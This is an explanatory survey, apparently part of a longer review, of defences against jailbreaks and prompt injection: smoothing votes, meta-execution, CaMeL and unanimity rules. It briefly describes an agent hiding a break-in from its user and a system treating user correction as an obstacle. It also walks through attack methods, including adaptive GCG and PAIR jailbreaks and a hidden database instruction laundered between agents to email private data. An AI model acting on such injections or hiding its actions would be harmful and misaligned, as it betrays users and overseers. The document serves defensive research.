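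In *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025) found that real attacks don't have such a sharp cutoff. Against Llama 2, the success rate of GCG fell roughly exponentially as more characters of the string changed, but their fitted curve levelled off at 1.3% instead of zero. It levelled off at 4.3% when the changed characters were in one block instead of scattered. They therefore replaced the original assumption with a weaker one, that an attack still works with probability at most ε after k or more changes. In their example, k is 6, ε is 5%, and ten copies are enough to block an attack at least 95% of the time.

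This is more realistic, but the guarantee requires ε to be a limit for each attack, and they estimate it from curves that average over many attacks. An average of 1.3% could include a few attacks that work on every altered copy. Voting would stop none of those, and an attacker would need to find only one.

SmoothLLM also makes the model worse at ordinary tasks. With 20 copies, each with 5% of its characters changed, accuracy on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, fell from 76.7% to 70.3% for Llama 2 and from 77.4% to 71.9% for Vicuna. Rewording can have a similar effect, as it did for Phi-4-mini in Liu's experiment.

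### Attackers who know about the defence

A defence that stops existing attacks may still fail against one designed to beat it. GCG needs gradients, which indicate how small changes to the prompt would affect the reply, and SmoothLLM's random edits and vote don't provide usable gradients. Robey and colleagues therefore built an imitation of their defence that did provide them, used GCG to find strings that beat the imitation, and tried those strings on SmoothLLM. The strings worked no better than ones designed for an undefended model.

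*Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) presents a newer defence of this kind and also tests it against an adaptive attack, but only one, PAIR. PAIR doesn't need gradients, because it uses a second language model to write a jailbreak, read the reply and try again. Kumarappan and Mehrotra assume that the attacker doesn't adapt to the altered copies.

These tests are encouraging but too limited to establish security. Cohen and colleagues point out that many defences for image classifiers seemed to work until someone tried a stronger attack. An obvious way to attack SmoothLLM is to search for a prompt that works on most altered copies, by altering each candidate many times and counting the successes. This would take more computation than searching for a fragile string. A fluent, persuasive prompt may already be robust enough, because a reader can understand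 it despite a few typing errors.

PAIR produces prompts of this kind, and SmoothLLM was much less effective against it than against GCG. SmoothLLM reduced PAIR's success rate by a factor of 29 on GPT-3.5 but only by about half on Vicuna and GPT-4.

### When the attack is in the meaning

Random typing errors can break an attack that depends on exact characters, but not one that depends on the text's meaning. For attacks that depend on meaning, *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) proposed a vote over reworded versions of the prompt that keep its meaning, such as paraphrases, summaries and translations. It reported the best balance of safety and usefulness among the defences it compared, on three models and three attacks.

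If the attack is in a prompt's meaning, a faithful paraphrase keeps it. Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) tested this in *Breaking the Assumptions* on six open-weight models with several defences. They used 100 fluent jailbreak prompts, collected mostly from public sources, that used role-play, invented characters or hypothetical scenarios. In one prompt, plane-crash survivors need practical help and an expert among them will answer any question.

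Three of the defences take votes over altered copies of the prompt. SmoothLLM used ten copies with random typing errors, and semantic smoothing used seven rewordings. Self-denoised smoothing hid 30% of the words, asked the model to fill them in, and repeated this seven times. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded.

| Model | No defence | Typing errors | Rewording | Hiding and restoring words |
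| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Granite 4.1 | 56% | 49% | 62.5% | 28% |
| Phi-4 | 24% | 38% | 32% | 36% |
| DeepSeek-r1 | 0% | 4% | 1.5% | 0% |
| Gemma 4, OLMo 3.1 and Qwen 3.6 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average of all six | 13.3% | 15.2% | 16.0% | 10.7% |

None of the three defences protected both of the vulnerable models. With rewording, the votes on a given prompt tended to be nearly all safe or nearly all jailbroken, so most of these failures remained persistent. Hiding words helped Granite considerably, perhaps because the restored text sometimes lost part of the role-play. But a model can often fill in the missing words from the rest of the story, which rebuilds the attack.

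Pratap and colleagues conclude that defences can make a model less safe, citing the rise from 24% to 38% on Phi-4. They suggest that typing errors disturb the wording the model learned to refuse but leave the request understandable. This is plausible, but the evidence is weak. The audit also tested a filter that deletes text from the end of a prompt and checks what remains. Such a filter should only be able to block prompts, yet the measured attack success rate on DeepSeek-r1 rose from 0% to 11% when it was used. Differences of about ten points may therefore come from chance or from details of the set-up.

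Voting may also have contributed to the rise on Phi-4. If single runs succeed 24% of the time on average, and most of those successes come from prompts that usually work, a vote among ten unaltered copies could raise the success rate to about 30%. Comparing the result with such a vote would show how much of the rise comes from the typing errors.

The audit is better evidence that these defences don't reliably stop fluent jailbreaks. The attackers didn't know about the defences, and prompts adapted to them would presumably have worked better. But four of the six models refused every prompt without any defence, so nearly all of the evidence comes from Granite and Phi-4.

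Errors that nobody planned can survive a changed prompt too, as many did in Zhang and colleagues' study of contracts.

A few votes can't certify a prompt as safe either. Pratap and colleagues calculate that if all seven rewordings get a safe answer, the usual statistical bound shows only that at least 59% of possible rewordings would get one. A guarantee about changed characters also doesn't cover a story that is manipulative from beginning to end. Maloyan uses a different measure of robustness, but the same limit applies, because the proved bound on a model's vulnerability covers only local changes to the input.

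Rewording might work better if it removed instructions, threats or role-play instead of preserving everything. For example, a model could extract only the dates and prices from an email. But the model that rewrites the text has to read the attack first, so it could fail in the same way as the model it is meant to protect.

### Giving each voter part of the evidence

Another approach is to divide the evidence among the voters, so that a manipulation confined to a few documents or training examples reaches only a few voters. This can work against any such manipulation, including one carried by the meaning of the text.

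Suppose an agent finds 20 web pages about a question, three of them malicious. If one model reads all 20, a single hidden instruction might control its answer. If 20 separate runs each read a different page, the malicious pages control at most three votes. If 12 of the other 17 runs give the right answer, that answer wins even if the remaining eight votes all go to the same wrong answer.

Suppose the evidence is split into k separate groups and each voter gets one group. An attacker who alters m documents can affect at most m groups, and so at most m votes. Moving one vote from the right answer to its closest rival reduces the lead by two, so the right answer is safe if its lead without the attack is greater than 2m. This holds regardless of what the documents contain or how persuasive they are.

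The same counting works for training data if each voter is a model trained on a different group of examples. A fixed rule should assign each example to a group based only on the example itself. If the groups depended on the order of the examples, adding one malicious example could move many others to different groups and change several models. An attacker who replaces an example may affect two groups, the one that loses the old example and the one that gains the new one.

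Smaller groups leave each attack with fewer votes but also give each voter less to go on. The following figures are invented to show how this can play out for one question, assuming that all the wrong votes go to the same answer:

| Number of voters | Right votes without an attack | Lead | Altered documents the vote can withstand |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 90% | 8 | 3 |
| 50 | 80% | 30 | 14 |
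| 250 | 60% | 50 | 24 |
| 1,000 | 51% | 20 | 9 |

Adding voters helps until they become so poorly informed that the lead shrinks. Some questions don't allow much division. If one document gives a company's income and another its costs, no voter who sees only one of them can work out the profit.

The guarantee also depends on how many documents an attacker can control. Someone who can alter only one encyclopedia page may be able to publish a hundred pages of their own for almost nothing. Grouping pages by publisher instead of counting each page separately would help, although an attacker could also set up many websites. The runs must not communicate before the vote, since a malicious document could then influence runs that never received it.

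Dividing the documents among the voters doesn't protect against manipulation in the question, because every voter reads the question. Protecting against that would require dividing the reasoning as well as the documents.

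## Can a task be divided so that no agent sees the whole attack?

A group of agents can process an input without any one of them reading more than a small piece of it. Christiano hoped this would make harmful inputs much harder to find, but nobody has shown that it does. He later decided his scheme can't work on its own. A less ambitious division, in which one model reads untrusted text and another chooses the actions, blocks nearly all prompt injections in published tests.

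### Multiplying the attacker's work

Christiano wanted each round of security amplification to multiply the difficulty of finding a harmful input. If each round doubles the attacker's work, twenty rounds make an attack about a million times as hard, whereas adding a day of work per round would delay the attacker by only twenty days.

The process starts with a person, or with an agent that imitates one and therefore shares the person's weaknesses, such as falling for tricks or giving in to threats. Each round then works as in iterated amplification, except that the group has to be harder to attack rather than more capable. The first agent must already be fairly secure. Christiano thought the method probably couldn't help an agent that often fails on random inputs.

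The method also has to protect against undiscovered weaknesses, because an attacker smarter than the defenders could exploit one they had missed.

### How meta-execution works

Meta-execution, Christiano's proposed method, builds a machine out of many copies of one agent. The copies exchange messages, which consist of text and pointers to other messages or agents. An agent can pass a pointer on without looking at what is behind it. The first agent receives a question such as "What should an agent in state S do after receiving input I?", where S and I are pointers. It then has four options:

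- follow a pointer and read the message behind it
- create a new agent
- send an agent a message and read the reply
- finish by replying to whoever asked the question

Suppose an agent must decide which of two very long numbers is larger. It can ask other agents how many digits each number has. If the counts match, it can ask for the first digit of each, then the second, and so on. No agent has to read either number in full.

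Each look or message uses one operation from a fixed budget, and an agent that asks a question must give part of its budget to the agent that answers. At the end, a program turns the group's answer into an output by asking simple questions about it, such as what its first character is.

### The magic phrase

In Christiano's first example, an agent fails whenever it reads the phrase "not playing solitaire", and nobody knows this. An attacker who discovers the phrase can make the agent fail every time, so a vote among copies that read the whole message would fail too.

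In meta-execution, the first agent sees only that there is a message consisting of some list of characters. Other agents divide the list into words, and a separate agent reads each word and answers questions about it. The group then builds the meaning from pointers. The message is an assertion that X has property Y, where Y is the absence of property Z, and Z is that someone is currently doing W. The group can work out what the message means even though no agent has seen its three words together.

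But the agents also write their own messages, and one of the agents might write the phrase. (In a harder version of the example, just thinking of it is enough.) Christiano suggested that the agents vary their behaviour at random, so that an attacker can't easily force them to produce any particular unusual phrase. The attacker would then have to create a situation in which the agents are likely to produce it anyway, which is probably much harder than sending it. The method doesn't help if the trigger is a phrase as common as "one more".

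Voting becomes useful again if meta-execution cuts an attack's success rate from 100% to, say, 10%, because a majority vote among seven independent runs then reduces it to 0.27%. Meta-execution therefore only has to make each attack unlikely to succeed, and reliability amplification can remove most of the remaining risk.

A long computation gives the phrase more chances to appear. If 10,000 agents take part and each has a one in 100,000 chance of producing it, at least one will do so about 9.5% of the time. If one occurrence is enough to ruin a computation, a majority vote among three complete computations fails about 2.5% of the time. If three copies vote at every step instead, the total risk is about three in a million. Lyons and Vanderkulk found the same advantage in voting after each module of a computer. Voting at every step requires steps whose answers a program can compare.

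Treating every word of a long message this carefully would be very slow, so Christiano proposed using the agents from earlier rounds of training. Once an agent can safely read whole sentences, the next group can divide a message into sentences instead of words.

### Persuasive arguments and bad intuitions

Dividing a text into words doesn't protect against an argument that is much more convincing than it should be, because somebody eventually has to judge the argument. Christiano expected this problem to arise when people evaluate arguments from AI systems smarter than they are.

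He proposed judging the argument abstractly. One agent would ask whether conclusion X follows from premises A and B without reading any of the three in full, and other agents would examine the parts. The group could then review the whole evaluation and ask whether someone who knew exactly how it had gone would agree that the argument deserved to persuade them.

If the group still accepts a bad argument, a single step may have misled the agent judging it, and dividing that step further might expose the mistake. Or every step may look fine while the sequence as a whole is misleading. An attacker might even find an argument that convinces the group and still looks convincing when the group examines its own evaluation, and again when it examines that examination. Further rounds of examination would not make such an argument any harder to find, so it would limit the security the method could achieve.

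Christiano could not think of a plausible example, and he wasn't sure that an argument that survived so much scrutiny would be a bad one. His doubt seems too generous to the judges in meta-execution, who might share a mistaken assumption at every level.

His third example is an intuition that nobody can break down. A person may answer a question immediately without being able to explain why, and a few such answers may be badly wrong. For instance, a thought experiment about simulations and torture might upset someone enough that they answer irrationally. The group could try random variants of the question, look for reasons to distrust the intuition, compare it with reactions to similar cases, and treat it as one piece of evidence among several. These precautions seem sensible for any important decision, but they help only if the intuition is wrong in a limited range of cases.

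### When is a smaller question simpler?

Christiano later sketched a mathematical argument for dividing questions. He imagined trying to produce a question at random, using any strategy that isn't deliberately harmful. Let µ(Q) be the probability of producing question Q. Its complexity is

k(Q) = −log µ(Q)

With base-2 logarithms, complexity is measured in bits, and each extra bit halves the probability. A question that comes up once in 1,024 tries has a complexity of ten bits.

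Half the time, the imagined process draws a random question, works out how the group would divide it, and picks one of the subquestions at random. Suppose every question has N subquestions, and let Q₁, Q₂ and so on be all the questions that lead to a subquestion Q′. Then

µ(Q′) ≥ (µ(Q₁) + µ(Q₂) + …) / 2N

The 2 appears because the process uses this strategy half the time, and the N because it picks one of N subquestions. If the original question Q accounts for less than 1/(2N) of the sum in brackets, µ(Q′) is larger than µ(Q), so Q′ is simpler than Q.

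A subquestion is simpler than the original question if it is hard enough to tell which question it came from. If the original is divided into 16 subquestions, someone who sees only one of them must have less than a 1 in 32 chance of guessing the original. Since 32 is 2⁵, the subquestion has to leave out about five bits of information. For example, "When did A happen?" might come from a question about the causes of the Great Depression, the consequences of the Spanish flu, or many other things. If 64 equally likely questions lead to it, it is at least one bit simpler than any of them.

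Suppose that every question complex enough to corrupt one agent can be divided repeatedly into simpler questions, until all the pieces are too simple to contain an attack. Then the simplest attack on the group must be more complex than the simplest attack on one agent. Building groups out of groups would further raise the complexity an attack needs.

Dividing a task so that no agent sees the whole attack depends on the simplest questions being safe. Christiano estimated that ten people working full time could write about two million random questions a year. He thought they might find attacks ten to a thousand times as often if they looked for them deliberately. A team could therefore test whether 10⁸ random questions are likely to include an attack on a careful, well-briefed person. He felt "pretty safe" relying on 10⁸ questions (about 27 bits) to contain no attacks and "pretty unsafe" relying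 on 10³⁰ (about 100 bits). The argument fails if useful reasoning requires pieces more complex than the simplest attack.

Christiano was sure that his definition of complexity was not the right one. One problem is that it measures how unlikely a person is to think of a question, whereas security depends on how hard an attacker has to search for it. For example, the strings that GCG adds to jailbreak prompts are extremely complex by this measure because nobody would type one by chance, but a program can find them.

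### Safe steps, unsafe computation

Christiano later added a note to his proposal saying that meta-execution on its own clearly can't work, though he still considered the general approach plausible. He didn't explain why in the note, but several objections from him and others may be part of the reason.

A commenter described one such attack in a contest Christiano held for criticisms of his approach. Meta-execution can carry out any computation, because one pointer can lead to the contents of a computer's memory and another can keep track of the current position. An input could therefore describe a malicious program, and the agents might run it one harmless step at a time. Computer security has a similar problem called return-oriented programming, in which an attacker who can't add code to a program takes control by chaining together fragments of its existing code.

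Agents that can run any program wouldn't necessarily run one they found in an email, but to refuse, they would have to notice what they were doing. William Saunders, a researcher who worked on related experiments, pointed out that limiting what each agent sees may make it harder for the group to detect a malicious input. Some of the security gained for each agent could therefore be lost for the group.

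A group can also go wrong without an attacker. In one of Christiano's examples, an agent asks what the user wants, gets a description of the user's values, and then asks which behaviour is best according to those values. Each question seems harmless, but together they make the system pursue a fixed guess about the user's values, and it may then treat the user's attempts to correct it as obstacles. Christiano thought it would be better to ask what to do given that the description is only a best guess, since checking with the user would then still be worthwhile. He concluded that good sense isn't enough and that the people operating the system need to understand which kinds of optimisation are dangerous.

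Eliezer Yudkowsky made a broader version of this objection in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute). He compared the scheme to the philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room, in which a person who knows no Chinese follows written rules to answer questions in Chinese. The whole room may understand Chinese, but the person doesn't and can't order the food they like in Chinese. Similarly, good people who each carry out one step of a huge computation can't make it serve good ends if none of them knows what it is doing.

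Yudkowsky asked how agents who each live for one day and start out knowing only arithmetic could invent Hessian-free optimisation, a method of training neural networks that requires calculus. They might do it by blindly running a program more intelligent than they are, but then their good intentions would not affect the result. If that program tried to maximise the agents' approval, Yudkowsky expected it to learn to manipulate them.

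Christiano agreed that good agents can carry out a harmful computation, but replied that particular kinds of optimisation cause misalignment. He therefore aimed to start with weak agents that don't do these kinds of optimisation internally and to combine them without introducing them. He thought the remaining disagreement was about how far intellectual work can be divided, and he wanted to settle it by experiment. This is a reasonable answer to the claim that such a system *must* fail. But he still needed a way to combine agents that makes them more capable without the dangerous optimisation, and he didn't claim to have one.

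### Abilities that can't be divided

People can do many things without knowing how they do them, and Wei Dai gave translation as an example. A good translator has learned from many sentences and applies that knowledge by reading a whole sentence, so a group in which nobody reads the whole sentence will translate worse.

Christiano accepted this loss and proposed to keep dividing tasks. After enough rounds, the group might not know French and could only suggest looking words up in a dictionary. He called the result an "impoverished overseer", equivalent to a person who can answer only the billion most common questions. He hoped that enough copies of this overseer could still reason their way to any conclusion and learn to consult outside experts safely.

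Dai replied that the loss would also affect the abilities meant to keep the system safe. To be helpful, an agent has to understand what a request means, what the user would object to, and when to ask. Much of this knowledge may be as hard to put into words as a translator's. An overseer without it would take requests too literally and often miss ambiguities. Learning it from outside experts brings back the original dilemma. Large questions could corrupt the experts and so corrupt what the overseer learns from them, while small questions might leave out what it needs.

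Christiano distinguished between incompetence and a refusal to accept correction. An agent that breaks into a bank account because it doesn't know the user would object has made a bad mistake. An agent that hides the break-in because it knows the user would object is much more dangerous. He thought even an impoverished overseer might reliably avoid the second kind of behaviour, so people could still correct its mistakes. This makes the problem smaller, but the overseer still needs to understand enough to recognise when it is hiding something.

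Meta-execution is too slow to use at every step, so developers have to train a new agent to give the group's answers by itself, and this agent reads its input directly. One critic asked why developers should divide a question into tiny pieces if they then train the agent only on the original question and the final answer. If the agent imitated the group perfectly, it would be just as secure. But training may make it vulnerable to new magic phrases that don't work on any human, and developers would need another way to find or prevent those.

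### Experiments with divided tasks

*Factored Cognition*, from the research non-profit Ought, describes a research programme on whether people, and later language models, can solve hard problems through small contributions from agents who don't know the whole task.

One of its early experiments, in 2018, was a programming relay in which each of 103 volunteers could work on a problem for ten minutes before leaving the code and notes for the next person. They solved four of the 40 problems they started in 48 total hours, although most of the problems received too little time for a fair test. The longest chain had 41 people and failed, probably because none of them found a mistake in a single line of code. The volunteers could read the whole problem and all the notes, so meta-execution would have been even more restrictive.

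A later experiment came closer to Christiano's idea of judging arguments in pieces. Ought (2020) asked experts to read film reviews and write claims about them, some true and some false. For each claim, an expert built a supporting argument from smaller claims and quotations, and another expert added quotations against it. Each judge saw only one step. An argument passed if the judges' combined estimate for every step was above a chosen threshold.

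| What the judges saw | Claims accepted that were true | True claims accepted | All claims judged correctly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The claim alone | 100% | 8% | 55% |
| Quotations for and against it | 82% | 36% | 65% |
| Smaller claims, each with quotations | 91% | 42% | 69% |

The difference between 55% and 69% is only seven of the 49 arguments. The researchers also chose the thresholds and the way of combining judgements after seeing the results. Three other settings gave accuracies of 67%, 59% and 55%. These results are weak evidence that dividing an argument helps people judge it.

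How the judgements were combined matters for voting. The best setting for the most detailed arguments came close to giving the most sceptical judge a veto, while using the median judgement with a high threshold gave only 55%. The judges tended to believe even false claims. When most judges lean the same way, a majority vote preserves their mistake, and one dissenter may be more informative than the majority.

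Some failures came from dividing the task. One false claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists, and quotations calling the activists "kids" and "brats" seemed to support it. Readers of the full review could tell that the activists were immature adults, but the evidence was scattered through the text, and no short quotation could convey it. An attacker could exploit this by choosing true quotations that mislead anyone who can't see the rest of the text.

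Language models can also do more when someone divides a task for them. EleutherAI, an AI research group, used this method to get GPT-3, a model from 2020, to do arithmetic that it could not do in one go, and MAKER later completed a million moves of the Towers of Hanoi. In both cases the researchers chose tasks with a known method, and neither experiment tested security. None of these experiments ran the direct test Christiano had suggested, which was to pick a simple idea and see whether people using meta-execution could make good decisions without ever encountering it, even when someone was trying to show it to them.

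### Why the work went quiet

Someone later asked on the Alignment Forum why people had almost stopped discussing security amplification and meta-execution. They had found only one passing reference in three years. The only reply was that a bureaucracy of well-behaved agents wouldn't necessarily behave well.

Nobody seems to have fully explained why, but there are several likely reasons. Christiano no longer believed that meta-execution could work alone, and the experiments with people were slow and inconclusive. Language models also became able to read long documents and reason about them directly, which made dividing everything into tiny questions less attractive. By 2022, Ought was publishing tools for writing programs that combine several calls to a language model.

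Christiano later founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), whose research has taken a different direction. ARC hopes to detect structure in a model as training creates it, and to use that structure to estimate how the model will behave over a given range of inputs. If this worked, it might reveal a rare failure that no test had triggered, without dividing the input.

### Separating reading from acting

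The idea of keeping dangerous text away from an important decision has returned in defences against prompt injection. In 2023 the programmer Simon Willison proposed a simple version, the Dual LLM pattern, which uses two language models. One, the planner, reads the user's request and decides what to do, but never sees untrusted text. The other, the reader, handles the untrusted text but has no tools, so it can't send emails or open files.

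CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, turns this into a complete system. Suppose a user asks an agent to find some meeting notes and email a summary to Alice:

1. The planner writes a short program that finds the notes, has the reader summarise them, and sends the summary to Alice.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It stores the notes under a name that the planner can refer to without seeing the contents.
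3. The reader summarises the notes and has no other influence on what happens.
4. The interpreter checks a set of security rules before it sends the email.

If the notes contain a hidden instruction to forward the user's files to a stranger, only the agent that reads them sees it. The instruction may corrupt that agent's summary, but it can't add a step to the program.

*CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that separating the two models protects the plan but not the data. If the user had asked the agent to send the summary to the address in the notes, an attacker could have replaced that address. CaMeL therefore labels every value with its source and who may read it. A rule can then forbid sending private information to an address from an untrusted document.

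The stored names work much like pointers in meta-execution, since the planner can use a value without reading it. But CaMeL lets one model read the entire attack and limits the harm that model can do. This avoids the hardest part of Christiano's problem. Even if the reader falls for an injection every time, so that p(x) is 1 and voting is useless, the injection can't add an action to the plan.

According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo, a standard test of prompt injection, while completing a similar share of the tasks. It was considerably more secure than marking untrusted text or repeating the user's request after it, defences that rely on the model to ignore the attack.

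Even with this protection, untrusted text can determine which of the planned steps the program takes. If the plan is to pay an invoice when the reader finds that it matches an order, an attacker who fools the reader can trigger the payment, unless a security rule prevents it. Having several readers vote could correct an occasional misreading, but it wouldn't help against a document that fools most of them. The planner also has to anticipate which steps will be needed. If a user asks an agent to do whatever an email requests, the planner can't see the requests, so it can't plan for any it didn't expect.

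### When secure agents talk to each other

CaMeL protects a single agent, and its guarantee can fail when several such agents work together. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues demonstrated this in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) with three CaMeL-protected agents. One searched a database, another sent messages, and a third coordinated them. The user asked the agents to summarize all the job applicants and send the summary to Julie on Slack, a messaging service. The researchers had hidden an instruction in the database to send the information to an outside email address.

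The first two steps went as planned. The database agent returned the applicants' details without its planner or the coordinator's planner seeing them. But the coordinator then included the summary, which contained the hidden instruction, in its request to the messaging agent. That agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, so its planner read the instruction and added a step that emailed the applicants' details to the attacker.

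Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering, because untrusted text becomes trusted when it passes from one agent to another. They prove that, under a mild assumption about what users can ask for, any system in which agents call each other in this way and at least one tool returns untrusted data can break the guarantee, even if every agent satisfies it separately. This is a concrete example in software of Yudkowsky's point about good parts and bad wholes.

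Protecting each agent separately still stops many attacks. In one earlier attack, hidden text in public data made a database agent open a private database. When the agent was protected by the CaMeL defense, the attack failed in all five trials because the text never reached the agent's planner.

The proposed solution, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and untrusted data between agents through separate channels. The receiving agent's planner reads the instructions and can refer to the data without seeing it. On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. The 0.2% is an average over the attacks in the test. An attacker who knew about boundary laundering would concentrate on attacks that use it, so the difference between 0.2% and zero may matter more than it appears.

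Multi-CaMeL also made the agents less able to complete their tasks. The loss tended to be smaller for more capable models and was modest for the strongest of the five tested, which suggests that better planners can work around the restriction. The researchers set no rules about where data could go in these tests, so the results measure only protection against changes to the plan. An attacker could still have altered the contents of a message already in the plan.

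## How should a system be built and tested against rare but persistent manipulation?

Voting can remove random failures, but a system needs other protection against inputs that cause most runs to fail. Where refusing is safe, requiring unanimous approval stops many manipulations that a majority vote would let through. Random tests are unlikely to include the worst input, so developers also have to search for it.

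### An agent that handles messages

Suppose an agent handles 10,000 messages a day and takes a harmful action at random in one run out of 1,000. It fails 10 times a day with a single run per message, and about once in 33 days with a majority vote of three runs per message.

An attacker then finds a message that fools 90% of runs and sends it five times a day. This adds 4.5 failures a day with one run per message and 4.9 with the vote. Voting still cuts total failures from 14.5 a day to 4.9, but the attacker causes nearly all of the remaining failures and could cause 486 a day by sending the message 500 times. An operator who looks only at the total would miss this risk.

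The system could instead act only when all runs propose the same action, and otherwise hold the message for a person. The table compares these rules, assuming that failed runs always propose the same action.

| Rule | Random failures per day | Failures per day from the crafted message | Ordinary messages held per day |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One run | 10 | 4.5 | 0 |
| Majority of 3 | 0.03 | 4.9 | 0 |
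| Majority of 5 | 0.0001 | 5.0 | 0 |
| All 3 agree | 0.00001 | 3.6 | 30 |
| All 10 agree | practically 0 | 1.7 | 100 |

Requiring ten runs to agree also gives the operator a warning, because the chance that all five crafted messages get through on the first day is only 0.5%. If a person recognises the crafted message the first time the system holds it, and blocks it from then on, the attack succeeds an average of about 0.5 times. However, that person has to spot the message among about 100 ordinary ones held the same day.

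The harm each failure does also matters. If the model that reads the messages can't choose the actions, as in CaMeL, a successful manipulation may produce nothing worse than a false summary.

### Requiring every reviewer to approve

Suppose one agent proposes actions and ten reviewers, each a separate run of a model, decide whether to approve them. If each reviewer wrongly approves a certain harmful action 60% of the time, all ten approve it only 0.6% of the time (0.6¹⁰), while a majority approves it 63% of the time. If each reviewer's error rate is 90%, all ten approve the action 35% of the time, and at 99% they do so about 90% of the time. So requiring unanimity can stop an input that fools most runs, but it does little against one that fools nearly all of them.

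Unanimity also blocks good actions. If each reviewer wrongly refuses 1% of the time, the system blocks about 10% of them. A rule between a majority and unanimity may be a better compromise:

| Approvals required | Harmful action passes (each reviewer fooled 60% of the time) | Harmful action passes (90%) | Harmful action passes (99%) | Good actions blocked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 of 10 | 63% | 99.8% | practically 100% | practically 0% |
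| 9 of 10 | 4.6% | 74% | 99.6% | 0.4% |
| 10 of 10 | 0.6% | 35% | 90% | 9.6% |
| 18 of 20 | 0.4% | 68% | 99.9% | 0.1% |

With enough reviewers, a rule of this kind works whenever the share of approvals it requires is above the rate at which a single reviewer approves harmful actions and below the rate for good ones. A majority vote sets that share at one half, but it can be set anywhere. If a harmful action fools each reviewer 60% of the time, requiring 18 approvals out of 20 is better than requiring ten out of ten at both blocking the harmful action and approving good ones, though it needs twice as many reviews. If the harmful action fools each reviewer 90% of the time, the 18-of-20 rule lets it through more often than the ten-of-ten rule does, because 90% is also the share of approvals it requires.

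These figures treat 60% as the chance of approval for a single action. If 60% is an average over many harmful actions, 0.6% is the best possible result. In the worst case, the reviewers all approve the same 60% of harmful actions every time and refuse the rest, so requiring unanimity still lets 60% through, however many reviewers there are. If the reviewers are different models, the share that gets through is their co-failure rate, meaning how often they all fail on the same action. Chen showed that this rate limits any method of choosing among models' answers.

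An attacker can also keep trying. If each attempt has a 0.6% chance of success, the attacker will need about 165 attempts on average, but each failed attempt leaves a refusal that an operator can see.

### When there is no safe default

Refusing to make a payment or send an email is usually safe, because a delay rarely does much harm. Refusing isn't safe for an agent that passes on emergency calls or controls a machine that can't safely stop. For these agents, blocking a good action is also a failure, so a stricter rule reduces one kind of failure but increases the other.

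Suppose one proposed action in 1,000 is harmful, and each of the ten reviewers would approve it 60% of the time. Out of 1,000 proposals, a majority rule lets through 0.6 harmful actions on average and blocks almost no good ones. Unanimity lets through 0.006 harmful actions but blocks about 96 good ones. Unanimity is better only if letting through a harmful action is at least 150 times as bad as blocking a good one.

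An attacker may want to cause refusals. When approval must be unanimous, an input that makes each reviewer refuse good actions 20% of the time blocks 89% of those actions. Consensus sampling has the same weakness when it assumes only one safe model. Kalai and colleagues note that an adversary can then force it to abstain.

*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* presents a variant of consensus sampling that never abstains, and also proposes learning from failures. When an output turns out to be unsafe, the system stops using the model that gave that output the highest probability when it handles similar prompts. This could help against an attacker who keeps repeating a trick, but only after someone recognises the harm.

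Where no safe default exists, the best solution may be to create one, such as a simple program that keeps a machine stable until a person takes over. If that is impossible, the one-half threshold is hard to avoid, because the system has to choose between two actions that could both be wrong.

### What a clean test shows

Suppose a developer runs the agent once on each of n randomly chosen messages and sees no failures. If the true average failure rate is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)ⁿ, which drops to 5% when p is about 3/n, since the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3. So the developer can be 95% confident that the average rate is below about 3/n.

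Testing an agent on 3,000 messages without a failure puts its failure rate below 0.1%, but an agent that handles 10,000 messages a day could still fail up to 10 times a day at that rate. Showing that it fails less than once a month takes about 900,000 test messages without a failure, or 2.7 million runs if each message is decided by a vote of three runs.

Even that many tests would reveal little about the crafted message. If the developer collected the test messages before the attack began, the crafted message isn't among them, and an agent that falls for it every time could still pass every test. DeepMind (2019) likewise pointed out that the usual practice of testing a model on separate data reveals its average performance. For the worst case, it described adversarial testing, training for robustness, and formal verification, which tries to prove that a system has a given property.

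### Dividing a test budget

A developer with a fixed number of runs can try more inputs or repeat the same ones. New inputs are better for measuring the average failure rate. With M randomly chosen inputs and R runs on each, the variance of the measured rate is

Var(p)/M + E[p(1 − p)]/(MR)

Var(p) is the variance of p(x) across inputs, and E[p(1 − p)] is the average of p(x)(1 − p(x)), which measures the randomness of single runs. If the total number of runs, MR, is fixed, increasing M shrinks the first term and leaves the second unchanged. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) derives a similar formula for models that grade other models' work.

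If a system fails 1% of the time on average, running it once on each of 1,000 inputs estimates that rate with a standard error of 0.31 percentage points. Running it five times on each of 200 inputs gives the same precision if the system is equally likely to fail on every input, but the standard error rises to 0.70 points if it always fails on certain inputs and never on the rest.

Real tests seem closer to the second case. According to *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026), differences between questions explain about 80% of the variance on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Under its method, the budget goes to new questions first and, when these run out, to new wordings of the prompt.

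Telling random failures from persistent ones still requires repeated runs, but only on the inputs that failed. If ten out of 10,000 inputs fail, rerunning each one ten times takes only 100 runs and also provides the data Liu's two-call test needs.

Testers should also run each known attack repeatedly. Five runs on one input without a failure show with 95% confidence that p(x) is below one half, and 29 show that it is below 10%. Someone who checks thousands of attacks needs more runs on each, because an attack that works half the time has a 3% chance of failing in all five runs. Testers should record the result of every run, not just the vote, because voting hides improvements in an attack that rarely works.

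In *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget*, Saha, Wagde and Kveton (2026) use a program that gives more runs to the items whose scores seem to vary most. This makes sense for noisy grades, but a simple version would be risky for rare failures. An input that passes its first three runs shows no variation, although its p(x) could easily be 10%.

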